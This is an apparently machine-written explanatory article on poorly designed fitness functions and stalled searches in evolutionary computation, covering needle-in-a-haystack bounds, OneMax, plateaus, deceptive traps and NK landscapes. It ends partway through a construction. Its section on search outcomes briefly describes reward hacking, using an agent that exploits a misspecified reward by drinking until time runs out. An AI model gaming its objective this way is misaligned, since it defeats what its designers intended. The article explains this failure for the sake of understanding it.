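# Poorly designed fitness functions and searches that fail to find a solution in large design spaces

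## What a fitness function does and how a search fails

A fitness function is a formula or procedure that scores a candidate design, so that a computer can compare many designs and look for better ones. The term comes from evolutionary computation, a family of methods that imitate natural selection to produce things such as circuits, schedules and robot controllers. The equivalent in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, is a loss, which training tries to minimize. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, it is a reward, which the program tries to maximize. The word "objective" covers all three.

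A badly built objective can lead a search to settle on a design that scores well but is not what the designer wanted, or to use up the available computation without finding an acceptable design. The second failure also depends on the size of the design space, and it can happen even when the goal is specified accurately.

### The search loop

An automated search of this kind has four parts. The first is the design space, the set of all candidates the search could in principle produce, such as all strings of *n* bits or all settings of a neural network's weights. The second is a way to produce new candidates, usually by altering old ones, and the third is an objective that scores them. The fourth is the budget, the amount of computation the search may use. Researchers usually count it in evaluations, each of which scores one candidate once.

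The textbook chapter *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?* describes the loop that nearly all evolutionary methods share. The algorithm starts by scoring a population of random candidates. It then selects parents, recombines them in pairs, mutates and scores the offspring, and chooses which individuals go on to the next generation. It repeats these steps until it finds a good enough candidate or reaches a limit.

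A toy problem from the same chapter is small enough to work through one generation by hand. The task is to find the whole number with the largest square. Each number is written in five-bit binary, which gives a design space of 32 numbers, and its score is its square, so 18 is written as 10010 and scores 324. The starting population could be 18, 12, 9 and 7, with scores of 324, 144, 81 and 49. One common rule selects each parent with a probability equal to its share of the total score, so 18 has a 54% chance on each draw and 7 has only 8%. If the draw picks 18 and 12, recombination cuts both strings after the first bit and swaps the tails, so 1|0010 and 0|1100 become 11100 and 00010, or 28 and 2. Mutation flips each bit with a small probability. In this example it flips the last bit of the first child, which makes 29, with a score of 841. If the best four of the six candidates survive, the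 next generation is 29, 18, 12 and 9. This generation required two new evaluations. The search moved toward larger numbers using only differences in score, without a rule that large numbers have a 1 on the left.

Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, uses a loss in place of a fitness function. The candidate is a complete setting of the network's weights. The procedure calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. In reinforcement learning the candidate is a policy, the rule a program (the "agent") uses to choose its actions. The agent acts, collects rewards, and adjusts its policy to raise the total, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Gradient descent can calculate a direction from the formula for the loss, while an evolutionary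 algorithm is a black-box search, which gets information about the objective only by evaluating candidates. All three methods need imperfect candidates to differ in score.

### The two jobs of an objective

An objective has to identify the design that the designer wants and rank the imperfect designs that the search meets on the way there. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) call these roles evaluation and guidance, and remark that conventional reinforcement learning confounds them by using one reward for both.

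A fitness function can identify the right solution and still fail to guide a search towards it. *Outlining a Practitioner's Guide to Fitness Function Design* (Wilkerson and Tauritz, 2010) gives the example of a requirement that some output be in sorted order. Suppose the output is ten different numbers, which have 3,628,800 possible orderings, and the function gives the sorted ordering 1 and every other ordering 0. A sorted list with two neighbours swapped then scores the same as a fully reversed list, so selection cannot favour the one that is nearly right. With a yes/no requirement like this, Wilkerson and Tauritz write, evolution degenerates into "basically a random search". If the function instead counts how many of the 45 pairs of numbers are in the right order, the reversed list scores 0, the list with one swap scores 44 and the sorted list scores 45. The sorted list still scores highest,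 but selection can now favour orderings that are closer to it.

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning tells readers to use the reward to communicate what they want, not how to achieve it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) observes that a reward which follows this rule is often just 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and that practitioners rarely use such rewards because they can be hard to learn from. It also points out that Sutton and Barto break the rule in their textbook by giving one of their agents a bonus for exploration.

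Guidance matters even when the goal is right because the search has a limited budget. Bratman and colleagues let the designer judge behaviour by one reward function and build a different one into the agent to guide it. They cite a result that, for an agent with unlimited capability, the best guiding reward does no better than the designer's own, so a separate guiding reward can help only an agent with limits.

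Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, show the effect on a small scale. A simulated bird lives on a grid of nine squares with three dead-end corridors, and a worm lies at the end of one of them. The designer's reward is 1 for eating a worm and 0 for everything else. The bird chooses each move by planning a fixed number of steps ahead, and if the worm is further away than that, every plan it compares has the same value. When a second procedure adjusted the reward while the bird was foraging, birds with short planning horizons ate more worms. A bird that planned six steps ahead did about equally well either way. Finding a good guiding reward also takes computing time, but Bratman and colleagues found, in a few simple test worlds and the board game Othello, that spending part of a fixed allowance of computing time on it improved results.

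A fitness function is misspecified if it ranks candidates differently from how the designer would, or if it gives the search no useful guidance towards what the designer wants. Checking only that the right design gets the top score will miss the second fault.

### Success, wrong convergence and stall

A search can end in three ways. It succeeds if it finds an acceptable design within its budget. It converges wrongly if it settles on a design that scores well but is not what the designer wanted, which is usually called reward hacking in learning systems. It stalls if the budget runs out before it finds an acceptable design.

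Booth and colleagues used a test world in which it is easy to see a search converge on the wrong behavior. An agent moves around a small grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns at random. The designer wants it to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. Because the agent must quench its thirst before it can eat, a designer might reward it for not being thirsty. But if being hungry and not thirsty earns at least as much as either of the states in which the agent has eaten, the best policy is to walk to the water and drink until time runs out, and an agent that does this has correctly learned the objective it was given. In a study of 30 experts in reinforcement learning, 53% wrote reward functions for this world whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. The experts tended to judge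 how good each single situation was, whereas the learning algorithm adds up the rewards over time.

A stalled agent in the same world would wander about and rarely eat. More computation may end a stall, but it only helps a search with the wrong goal to reach that goal more reliably. The designer can see a stall in the score, but has to look at the design itself to notice wrong convergence, because the score is good in that case. Which failure is more common is an empirical question.

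### What "converge" can mean

People often say that a failed search "did not converge", but this phrase is ambiguous because a population can converge without finding a solution.

Selection copies the better candidates and discards others, so the members of a population grow alike. One convention counts a position in the string as converged once 95% of the population share the same value there. Suppose the number 18 had dropped out of the toy problem early by chance. The three survivors, 12, 9 and 7, all begin with a 0, so recombining them cannot produce a number above 15. Only a mutation of the first bit can. Such a mutation is easy with five bits, but mutation is much less likely to succeed when an improvement needs several changes at once. Researchers call it premature convergence when a population becomes uniform before it contains a good solution. If no acceptable design turns up afterwards,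 the search has stalled, even though the population has converged in the sense that its members have become alike.

The overview *Evolutionary Computing* describes selection and variation as opposed forces, where selection pushes towards quality but reduces diversity, and variation restores it. The designer has to balance them with little theory to help, so many algorithms give even weak candidates a small chance of becoming parents. *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?* lists four usual stopping rules: a limit on computing time, a limit on evaluations, a long spell without improvement, and a fall in diversity below some threshold. None of these shows whether a run has gathered around the solution or around something useless, and the last two stop the run in either case.

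Mathematicians use the word differently again. In 1994 Günter Rudolph, in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, defined an algorithm as convergent if

lim P(*Z*ₜ = *f*\*) = 1 as *t* → ∞,

where *Z*ₜ is the best score in the population at generation *t* and *f*\* is the highest score that any design has. He proved that the classic genetic algorithm, which evolves bit strings by selection, recombination and mutation, never converges in this sense. Mutation can always destroy the best string, so the population finds the optimum and loses it again for ever. A version that simply stores the best string found so far does converge, for any objective of the type he considered. Rudolph later extended the theory beyond bit strings in *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces*.

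Rudolph gives a short form of the proof in *Finite Markov Chain Results in Evolutionary Computation*. Suppose a single mutation can turn any design into any other with probability at least δ > 0. Then the probability that the search has not found the optimum after *t* generations is at most (1 − δ)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero as *t* grows.

The usefulness of this bound depends on how small δ is. If mutation flips each of *n* bits independently with probability *p*, the chance of turning a string into one that differs in *H* places is *p*ᴴ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᴴ. With 100 bits and the common choice of *p* = 1/*n*, this chance is 10⁻²⁰⁰ in the worst case, where every bit differs. The bound then becomes informative only after roughly 10²⁰⁰ generations. The design space has about 10³⁰ strings, so checking every one would be far quicker. Rudolph wrote in 1994 that the guarantee is "not of practical interest",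 since anyone can enumerate a finite space in finite time.

Two results from his survey show how little we can infer from the guarantee about a search with a finite budget. Both concern an algorithm that holds one string, flips each bit with probability *p* = 1/*n*, and keeps the better of the old and new strings. The first objective is the number of 1s in the string. The algorithm then needs at most about *e* · *n*(ln *n* + 1) evaluations on average to reach the all-ones string, which is around 217 for 20 bits. The second objective is minus the number of 1s, except that the all-ones string scores 1. The best design, the design space, the algorithm and the guarantee are all unchanged, but the scores now lead towards the all-zeros string. From there, only a mutation that flips every bit at once can improve the score, which takes *n*ⁿ evaluations on average, or about 10²⁶ for 20 bits. At a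 million evaluations a second, the search would take about three trillion years, while checking every string in the space would take about one second.

### Other causes of a stall

A search can stall even when the fitness function is well designed, because the encoding, the scheme for storing designs in the computer, may be unable to represent the solution. For example, five bits cannot represent the number 40, so a search over five bits cannot find it, however the candidates are scored.

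The operators that produce new candidates may also be unable to reach the solution from the current ones. On Rudolph's second objective, a version of the algorithm that flips exactly one bit at a time never leaves the all-zeros string, however long it runs. An algorithm that uses recombination without mutation generally has no guarantee of reaching the optimum either. *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?* notes that the limit proofs require variation to be able to reach every possible solution, and that many working implementations don't meet this requirement.

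How well an objective works also depends on the settings of the search. Booth and colleagues ranked many reward functions for their food-and-water world by how well agents trained on them performed, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were largely uncorrelated. Some reward functions produced poor results at 0.99 and good ones at 0.8 with nothing else changed, so anyone who had tried only 0.99 would have blamed the reward function.

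A search can also fail because its evaluation budget is too small or the program contains a mistake. A search that needs 200 evaluations on average will often fail with 50, however good the objective. Evolutionary algorithms normally maximise, so a designer who wants to minimise a cost has to reverse its sign. If they forget, the search favours the most expensive designs. Many of these faults produce the same result, a run that ends without a usable design, so the designer needs further tests to identify the cause.

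## Objectives that score every failure alike

The simplest objective that gives no guidance, which researchers call a needle in a haystack, scores one design 1 and every other design 0. On strings of *n* bits, a candidate *x* scores 1 if it equals a target string *a* and 0 otherwise. This objective identifies the right design, but almost the whole design space is a plateau, a connected region in which every candidate has the same score.

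### What it costs to find a needle

Suppose every failure scores the same, the target is equally likely to be any of the *N* = 2ⁿ strings, and the search can learn about it only by scoring candidates. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization* (Droste, Jansen and Wegener, 2003) proves that the best possible search then needs (*N* + 1)/2 evaluations on average.

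Half of the proof shows that a search can achieve this figure by trying the strings in random order without repeats. The target is equally likely to be at any position in that order, so its average position is (1 + 2 + … + *N*)/*N* = (*N* + 1)/2. With 20 bits, *N* is 1,048,576 and the average is about 524,288.

The other half shows that no strategy does better. A search that follows a fixed rule chooses each string based on the scores so far. Every failure scores 0, so the rule generates the same list of strings wherever the target is. The target is equally likely to be anywhere in that list, which again gives an average of (*N* + 1)/2, or more if the list contains repeats. A search that uses random numbers in effect picks one of these lists at random, so its average can't be lower than the best list's.

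A more sophisticated search therefore doesn't help. A larger population or a different mutation rate changes the order in which the search tries strings, and on a needle all orders are equally good. *Upper and Lower Bounds* covers every black-box method, and *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) explains that, as a result, no hill climber, evolutionary algorithm or ant-colony method can solve the needle problem in less than exponential time. Sophisticated methods often do worse than trying each string once, because they revisit strings. Even drawing strings at random, with repeats allowed, takes only *N* evaluations on average, twice the optimum.

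The theorem depends on both of its assumptions. If the designer knows that good designs tend to lie in one part of the space, the search can look there first and finish sooner, although that information comes from the designer, not the scores. Anyone who can read the formula for the score can read *a* directly from it, and Droste and colleagues call the problem trivial in that case.

### Counting the correct bits

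A different objective gives the candidate one point for each bit that matches the target. When the target is all 1s, the score is the number of 1s, and researchers call this objective OneMax. The best design is the same as before, but the failures now have different scores.

The simplest evolutionary algorithm is the one-parent search from the previous section, which flips each bit of its current string with probability 1/*n*. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014) defines a version in which the new string replaces the old one if its score is at least as high. We can derive its running time on OneMax in a few steps.

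1. Suppose *k* bits are still wrong. One way to improve is to flip exactly one wrong bit and leave the rest alone. For any particular wrong bit, the probability of this is (1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹.
2. The factor (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹ is always at least 1/*e*, or about 0.37. There are *k* wrong bits to choose from, so the probability of an improvement is at least *k*/(*en*).
3. The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most *en*/*k* evaluations.
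4. The score never falls, so the search has to wait at most once for each value of *k*. The total is at most *en*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*), and the sum in brackets is about ln *n* for large *n*.

This gives a running time of about *e* · *n* · ln *n* evaluations, which is 163 for 20 bits. The last few corrections take most of these evaluations. On average, the next improvement takes at most five or six evaluations when ten bits are wrong, but up to 54 when only one is wrong.

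The figure of 217 in the previous section is an upper bound for the same search. It is generous because it allows for a start with every bit wrong, and because it ignores lucky mutations that correct two bits at once. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) quotes a more precise formula for a mutation rate of 1/*n*,

*en* ln *n* − 1.8925*n* + (*e*/2) ln *n* + 0.5978,

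which gives about 130 for 20 bits. Whichever figure we use, the search needs over 2,000 times fewer evaluations than the best possible search for a needle in the same space, and the gap widens quickly with longer strings.

A clever search strategy does help on OneMax. Flipping the bits one at a time, and keeping each flip that raises the score, finds the target in at most 21 evaluations. Even better strategies exist for long strings. *Playing Mastermind With Constant-Size Memory* (2011) compares the problem to the board game Mastermind, in which a player deduces a hidden code from the number of correct pegs in each guess, and shows that a search can find the target in a number of evaluations proportional to *n*/log *n*.

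Identifying one string among 2²⁰ takes 20 bits of information. A OneMax score on 20-bit strings has 21 possible values, so one evaluation can supply up to 4.4 bits. The first evaluation on a needle function supplies about 0.00002 bits on average, because the score is almost certain to be 0. An evolutionary algorithm can't use even that, because it has no basis for choosing between parents. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) notes that optimising a needle function is equivalent to running the algorithm with selection switched off.

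### How designers create plateaus by accident

Designers rarely intend to write a needle-in-a-haystack objective, which gives every failure the same score. The most direct way to end up with one is to use a single pass/fail test, like the yes/no sorting requirement in the previous section. If a bridge must carry ten tonnes, for example, the designer can instead score each design by the load at which it fails. This needs the same simulation as a pass/fail score, and it distinguishes a bridge that fails just below ten tonnes from one that fails under a much smaller load.

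Multiplying several measures together can have the same effect. A designer might score a delivery drone by its range times the weight it delivers intact, because a useful drone needs both. But if nearly every early design drops its parcel, nearly every score is 0, and a drone that flies ten kilometres scores the same as one that never leaves the ground. Adding the two measures would reward flight, but the search could then settle on a drone that flies a long way and delivers nothing.

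Hard constraints are harder to spot because they look like part of the problem. Droste and colleagues give an example with shortest paths, a problem that ordinary algorithms solve easily. Each candidate is a tree of connections from a starting point to every other location, scored by the total length of the paths to those locations. Missing connections are naturally given infinite length, so any tree that includes one has an infinite total. If the usable connections form just one complete tree, all the other trees tie at infinity, which makes this a needle-in-a-haystack problem. With ten locations, there are 100 million possible trees. Droste and colleagues also show that if the objective gives the length of the path to each location separately, the number of evaluations needed grows only in proportion to the number of locations.

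Another of their examples is the search for the largest clique in a network, meaning the largest group whose members are all connected to each other. The objective scores a clique by its size and gives 0 to any group that is not a clique. In a network of 50 people where half of all pairs know each other, a random group of 25 has a chance of about 1 in 2³⁰⁰ of being a clique, so a search that starts from such groups will get only zeros. Small groups are more informative. A search can score all 1,225 pairs, reconstruct the network from the results, and work out the largest clique without any further evaluations, though the computation may take a very long time. So a plateau can cover nearly all of a space without making the problem a needle in a haystack, if the designer knows where the informative candidates are.

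Designers sometimes have a good reason to give a design a score of zero. In *A Minimal Developmental Model Can Increase Evolvability in Soft Robots*, Kriegman, Cheney and colleagues (2017) scored simulated robots by how far they travelled relative to their volume, but gave 0 to any robot that rolled over onto its top. The rule was meant to stop rolling balls from crowding out more interesting ways of moving, but the search got no information from the robots that broke it. When the researchers generated 1,000 random robots of each of two types, zero was the most common score in both groups, mainly because most designs didn't move at all.

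Rounding can also flatten an objective designed to give partial credit. If a designer scores a classifier on 1,000 examples and rounds its accuracy to the nearest whole percent, most changes that correct one or two examples will leave the score unchanged. Smooth formulas can have the same problem, though it is harder to notice. In *Searching the Landscape of Flux Vacua with Genetic Algorithms*, Cole, Schachner and Shiu (2019) looked for solutions of string theory with particular physical properties, and usually scored each property with a bell curve centred on the value they wanted. In theory a bell curve is never flat away from its peak. But in the 64-bit arithmetic that most programs use, its value rounds to exactly 0 at about 39 standard deviations from the centre, so if a designer picks too narrow a curve, every candidate outside a small region around the target gets the same score.

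Cole and colleagues say a genetic algorithm works only if the score is well behaved in some neighbourhood of the best solution. They check this by measuring whether scores rise as candidates get closer to that solution. Scores did rise this way in their own problems, and their genetic algorithms did better than random choice. The check requires a known solution to measure distances from, so it is more useful for understanding a search that has worked than for fixing one that has found nothing.

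### Learning as a source of partial credit

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) showed that learning can help evolution find a single rewarded design without changing which design is rewarded. They simulated organisms with 20 genes, each controlling one possible connection in a small neural network. Only one combination of connections gave any advantage, and an evolutionary search without learning never found it.

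They then allowed each gene to take one of three values. A 1 meant that the connection was present, a 0 that it was absent, and a ? that the organism could set it during its life. The organism learned by setting all its switchable connections at random on each trial, and it stopped and kept the right combination if it found it. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes a population of 1,000 organisms with 1,000 trials each. Each gene started as ? with probability 0.5, and as 1 or 0 with probability 0.25 each. The right combination was all 1s, and organisms that found it earlier were more likely to become parents.

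An organism with no wrong genes and *k* question marks succeeds on each trial with probability 1/2ᵏ. With 15 question marks, it has about a 3% chance of success within 1,000 trials. With ten, the chance rises to 62%, and with five, success is almost certain and takes 32 trials on average. An organism with even one 0 can never succeed. Replacing a ? with a 1 therefore tends to bring more offspring, and replacing it with a 0 brings fewer, so evolution can approach the solution gradually even though the reward is still all-or-nothing. Organisms pass on the genes that made the solution easier to learn, but not what they learned.

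The slope covers only a small part of the space. By Houghton's figures, about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong genes, and the chance that at least one organism in the first generation finds the combination is roughly 40%. Once some organisms find it, selection works quickly. In Houghton's account, the 0s had disappeared by about generation 20, leaving 55% 1s and 45% question marks, and the proportions then stayed about the same. Hinton and Nowlan explain that the question marks persist because an organism with only a few switches left to set can get them right after a few trials, so having the last genes fixed from birth gives little advantage.

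This result is consistent with the bound on needles. A thousand organisms with a thousand trials each make up to a million trials per generation. Each trial tests one combination, so that is already more than the 524,288 evaluations that a plain list needs on average. Learning reduced the number of organisms needed. Hinton and Nowlan point out that the search produced far fewer than 2²⁰ of them, and that a trial is much quicker and takes much less energy than making a new organism. An engineer would gain in the same way only if testing a variation on a design took much less time or money than building a new one.

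Learning also fixed a second problem. Without it, an organism with the right combination of genes would usually fail to pass it on, because its partner would have different genes and recombination would break up the combination. Hinton and Nowlan calculated that such an organism would have, on average, fewer than one equally good offspring, so the combination would die out even if evolution found it many times. Learning raised that average above one.

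Houghton's own experiment replaced learning with cooperation. He put 1,024 organisms into random groups of four and counted a group as fit if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had a 1. This gave organisms partial credit for incomplete solutions. The average number of 1s per organism climbed quickly from 6 to 16, then slowed down because a group at that average already has a 97% chance of being fit, which leaves little pressure to improve. When he added a bonus for individuals with all 20, the average rose rapidly to 20.

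Kriegman and colleagues applied the idea to simulated robots whose bodies were grids of 48 soft blocks. Some robots kept one shape for life, while others changed steadily from one shape to another, so that a single evaluation tested a range of shapes. After 2,000 generations, the best changing robots travelled significantly further for their volume than the best fixed ones. But Kriegman and colleagues had set the mutation rate high to make good designs hard to find, so it is unclear how much changing bodies would help in an easier search.

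### Partial credit in the evolution of EQU

The clearest experiment on partial credit is in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003). It used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Each population held 3,600 programs. The starting program was 50 instructions long and could only copy itself. With 26 possible instructions at each position, there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ programs of that length.

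The target was a logic function called EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logic instruction was NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, and EQU takes at least five NAND operations. As a reward, a program that performed EQU ran 32 times faster. In the main experiment, Lenski and colleagues also rewarded eight simpler functions with speed-ups from 2 to 16 times, depending on how many NAND operations each one takes. The rewards multiplied together, but a missing function left the product unchanged instead of setting it to zero, so multiplying them didn't create a plateau like the one in the drone example.

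| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tested more distinct programs on average, 21.5 million against 12.2 million. They tested more because their programs tended to be shorter and reproduced faster.

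Lenski and colleagues also took the first program that performed EQU in one population and disabled each of its 60 instructions in turn. They found that 35 were necessary for EQU, and 22 of those were also necessary for simpler functions. The mutation that completed EQU changed one instruction, but it depended on many others that had spread earlier because they were useful for other functions.

No particular intermediate step was essential. EQU evolved in some populations under each of the 36 reward schemes that left out one or two simpler functions. The overall success rate fell from 46% to 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. A search may therefore still succeed if a designer who has to guess at intermediate goals leaves out a useful one.

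But the experiment doesn't show that every kind of partial credit will work. The simpler functions were real components of EQU, made from the same instruction, and Lenski and colleagues knew this when they chose them. They anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck", and replied that evolutionary theory requires complex features to build on simpler ones that were useful themselves. That is a good answer about biology, but a designer still has to find such components when nobody knows what the solution looks like. Even with every function rewarded, 27 of the 50 populations failed to evolve EQU within the run.

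Finding no EQU in 50 populations shows that success is rare, but not that it is impossible. If 6% of populations could evolve EQU without help, there would still be an almost 5% chance of seeing none in 50. Rewarding only EQU also didn't make the objective completely flat, because programs still competed to copy themselves quickly. That competition favoured short programs with less spare material to build on, which may account for some of the failure.

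Barton and Zuidema (2003) agree that EQU depended on the rewarded steps leading up to it, but warn against applying the details to living things. Some populations reached EQU through a harmful mutation that a second mutation turned into an advantage. Such pairs arise at a rate of about μ₁μ₂/*s*, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two mutation rates and *s* is the harm done by the first mutation. Avida's mutation rate per instruction was high enough for these pairs to appear fairly often, but they would be much rarer in most real organisms.

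### When a plateau is harmless

Many searches cross plateaus easily. A search that accepts new candidates with the same score as the old one can move across a flat region by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateau Functions* (2018) describes this as an unguided random walk. Its duration depends mainly on the distance to the exit.

Suppose we take OneMax and flatten it near the top, so that every string with between 1 and *r* wrong bits has the same score. The search climbs as usual until *r* bits are wrong and then has to drift. According to a result quoted by Eremeev (2020), in *On Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms Optimizing Fitness Functions with a Plateau*, the one-parent search takes about

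*n*ʳ / (*r*! · *P*)

evaluations for large *n*, where *P* is the probability that a mutation flips between 1 and *r* bits. The term *n*ʳ/*r*! is roughly the number of strings with exactly *r* wrong bits, so the search pays about as much as it would to visit each of them once or twice. With 100 bits, the formula gives about 9,000 evaluations for *r* = 2 and 270,000 for *r* = 3. A needle in the same space would take about 6 × 10²⁹.

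Drift requires the search to accept ties. A search that accepts only strict improvements has to leave the plateau in a single mutation. With 100 bits and two of them wrong, that takes about 27,000 evaluations on average, compared with 9,000 when ties are accepted. With three wrong, it takes about 2.7 million, compared with 270,000. Changing "better than" to "at least as good as" in the program is enough to make the search accept ties.

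On a needle-in-a-haystack function, drift rarely gets near the target, because most strings have about half their bits wrong and a random walk spends most of its time among them. Even if a walk over 20-bit strings comes within one bit of the target, the next single-bit change is 19 times as likely to move it away as to reach the target.

A plateau is also harmless if enough designs are acceptable. If *K* of the *N* designs are acceptable, trying designs in random order finds the first one after (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1) evaluations on average. For 20-bit designs, 1,000 of which are acceptable, that is about 1,050 evaluations, even if every failure scores 0.

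The Avida populations also had to drift, because no single mutation of the starting program could produce even the simplest rewarded function. Some of the necessary instructions had to appear before they brought any reward. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, 111 steps separated the starting program from the first one to perform EQU. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 18 lowered it and 48 made no difference.

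## Objectives that lead the search away from the solution

A plateau gives a search no direction to follow. A deceptive objective is worse, because the small changes that raise the score lead away from the best designs. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) illustrates this with the finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. To escape, a person must first push the fingers together, because the obvious move, pulling them apart, tightens the tube. A fitness function that rewarded pulling would therefore lead the search away from the solution.

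David Goldberg introduced the term "deception" in 1987 for problems in which short pieces of a string look good separately but combine into the wrong solution. Lehman and Stanley use it more loosely, for any problem on which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their definition makes it true by definition that deception causes failure, and it also covers needle-in-a-haystack problems, where the scores give no indication of where the solution is. Goldberg's narrower sense is more useful for working out why a search failed.

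### A trap on four bits

A trap function is the standard example of deception. In this one, the score depends only on how many 1s a four-bit string contains.

| Number of 1s | Strings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

The best string is 1111. Suppose a hill climber flips one randomly chosen bit at a time and keeps the change only if the score rises. If it starts at 0110, flipping either of the 1s raises the score from 1 to 2, and flipping either of the 0s lowers it to 0. The climber therefore flips both 1s to 0 and arrives at 0000, which scores 3. All four neighbours of 0000 score 2, so it stays there.

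A string with three 1s scores 0, so all four possible flips improve it, but only one of them leads to 1111. The climber succeeds if it starts at 1111 (probability 1/16), or if it starts at one of the four strings with three 1s and flips the right bit (4/16 × 1/4 = 1/16), so its total chance is 1/8. The same reasoning gives 2/2ⁿ for a trap on *n* bits, or one in 524,288 for 20 bits. Restarting the climber from new random strings until it succeeds would take more work than checking every string.

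Recombination doesn't help either, because the shorter pieces of the solution look bad. Averaged over all the strings that contain them, the pieces score as follows:

| Piece | Average score with 0s | Average score with 1s |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| First two bits | 2 | 1.25 |
| First three bits | 2.5 | 2 |

Selection favours 0s at every size until all four 1s are present together. This is deception in Goldberg's original sense.

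The one-parent search from the earlier sections, which flips each bit with probability 1/*n*, takes *n*ⁿ evaluations on average to escape from the all-zeros string. Rudolph's second objective was a trap of this kind.

### Gaps of k bits

Deception can also affect only a small region near the solution. Suppose we modify OneMax, which counts the correct bits, to give a very low score to every string with between 1 and *k* − 1 wrong bits. The search climbs easily until only *k* bits are wrong. Correcting some but not all of them then lowers the score, so the search has to correct all *k* in a single mutation.

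That mutation must flip the *k* wrong bits and leave the others alone, which has a probability of (1/*n*)ᵏ(1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The average wait is therefore between *n*ᵏ and *e* · *n*ᵏ evaluations. For 100 bits this gives:

| Gap | Average evaluations | Time at a million evaluations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 27,000 | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 bits | 2.7 million | 3 seconds |
| 5 bits | 26 billion | 7 hours |
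| 10 bits | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 8 million years |

Accepting ties doesn't help the search cross this gap, because the strings in between score lower. On a plateau of the same width, a search that accepts ties can drift across much faster. A higher mutation rate does help with the gap. Flipping each bit with probability 5/100 instead of 1/100 cuts the evaluations needed to cross a five-bit gap by a factor of about 60, to about 420 million. But to choose that rate, the designer has to know or guess the width of the gap.

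### Many peaks

A gap usually arises because parts of a design depend on each other. For example, a larger gear may help only if the designer also fits a stronger shaft, and either change alone makes the machine worse. When many parts interact like this, the objective becomes rugged, meaning it has many local peaks, which are designs that no single change can improve.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model lets researchers control how much the parts of a design interact. A design has *N* parts, each set to 0 or 1, and each part's contribution to the score depends on its own setting and those of *K* other parts. For each part, the model draws a random contribution for every combination of those *K* + 1 settings. A design's score is the average of its *N* contributions.

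With *K* = 0, each part has a setting that is better however the others are set, so there is only one peak. If two parts depend on each other, and the best combination is 11 and the second best is 00, both are peaks, because changing either part alone gives a worse combination. The second best is equally likely to be any of the other three combinations, so there are two peaks a third of the time and one otherwise, an average of 4/3.

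We can extend this calculation if the parts form separate groups of *m* = *K* + 1, with each part depending on all the others in its group. Each combination of settings within a group then has its own random score. It is a peak if it beats its *m* neighbours, which has a probability of 1/(*m* + 1), so a group has 2ᵐ/(*m* + 1) peaks on average. The whole design is at a peak when every group is, so we multiply the averages for the groups. For 20 parts, the results are:

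| *K* | Groups | Average number of peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 groups of 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 groups of 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 5 groups of 4 | 336 |
| 4 | 4 groups of 5 | 809 |
| 9 | 2 groups of 10 | 8,666 |
| 19 | 1 group of 20 | 49,932 |

Other patterns of dependence change the middle rows but not the first or last. The design space is the same size in every row. With *K* = 19, about one design in 21 is a peak, and a design's score does not help predict the scores of its neighbours.

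The number of peaks is a poor guide to difficulty on its own. With *K* = 4 there are about 809 peaks, but a designer who knows the groups can try the 32 combinations for each group separately and find the best design in at most 128 evaluations. *Double Trouble* (2007) gives an example from chemistry, finding the lowest-energy arrangement of a cluster of atoms. A cluster of 38 atoms is harder to solve than some clusters of up to 60, although it has far fewer local optima. One explanation is that its good arrangements fall into two separate regions, and the region containing the best one is believed to be about a tenth the size of the other.

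Ruggedness and deception are different properties. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) cites an argument that a lot of interaction between parts is necessary, but not sufficient, for an objective to be deceptive.

### Objectives with one peak that takes too long to reach

A hill climber can take a long time to reach any peak, even when there is only one. Jeffrey Horn, David Goldberg and Kalyanmoy Deb showed this in *Long Path Problems* (1994) by building objectives in which the uphill route to the peak passes through an enormous number of strings.

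The three-bit version of the path is 000, 001, 011, 111, 110. Each string differs from the next by one bit and scores more than the one before. The other three strings score less than anything on the path, and their scores rise as they lose 1s, so they lead back towards 000. To extend the path by two bits:

1. Put 00 in front of every string on the old path.
2. Add one connecting string, made of 01 followed by the last string on the old path.
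3. Go back along the old path in reverse order, with 11 in front of every string.

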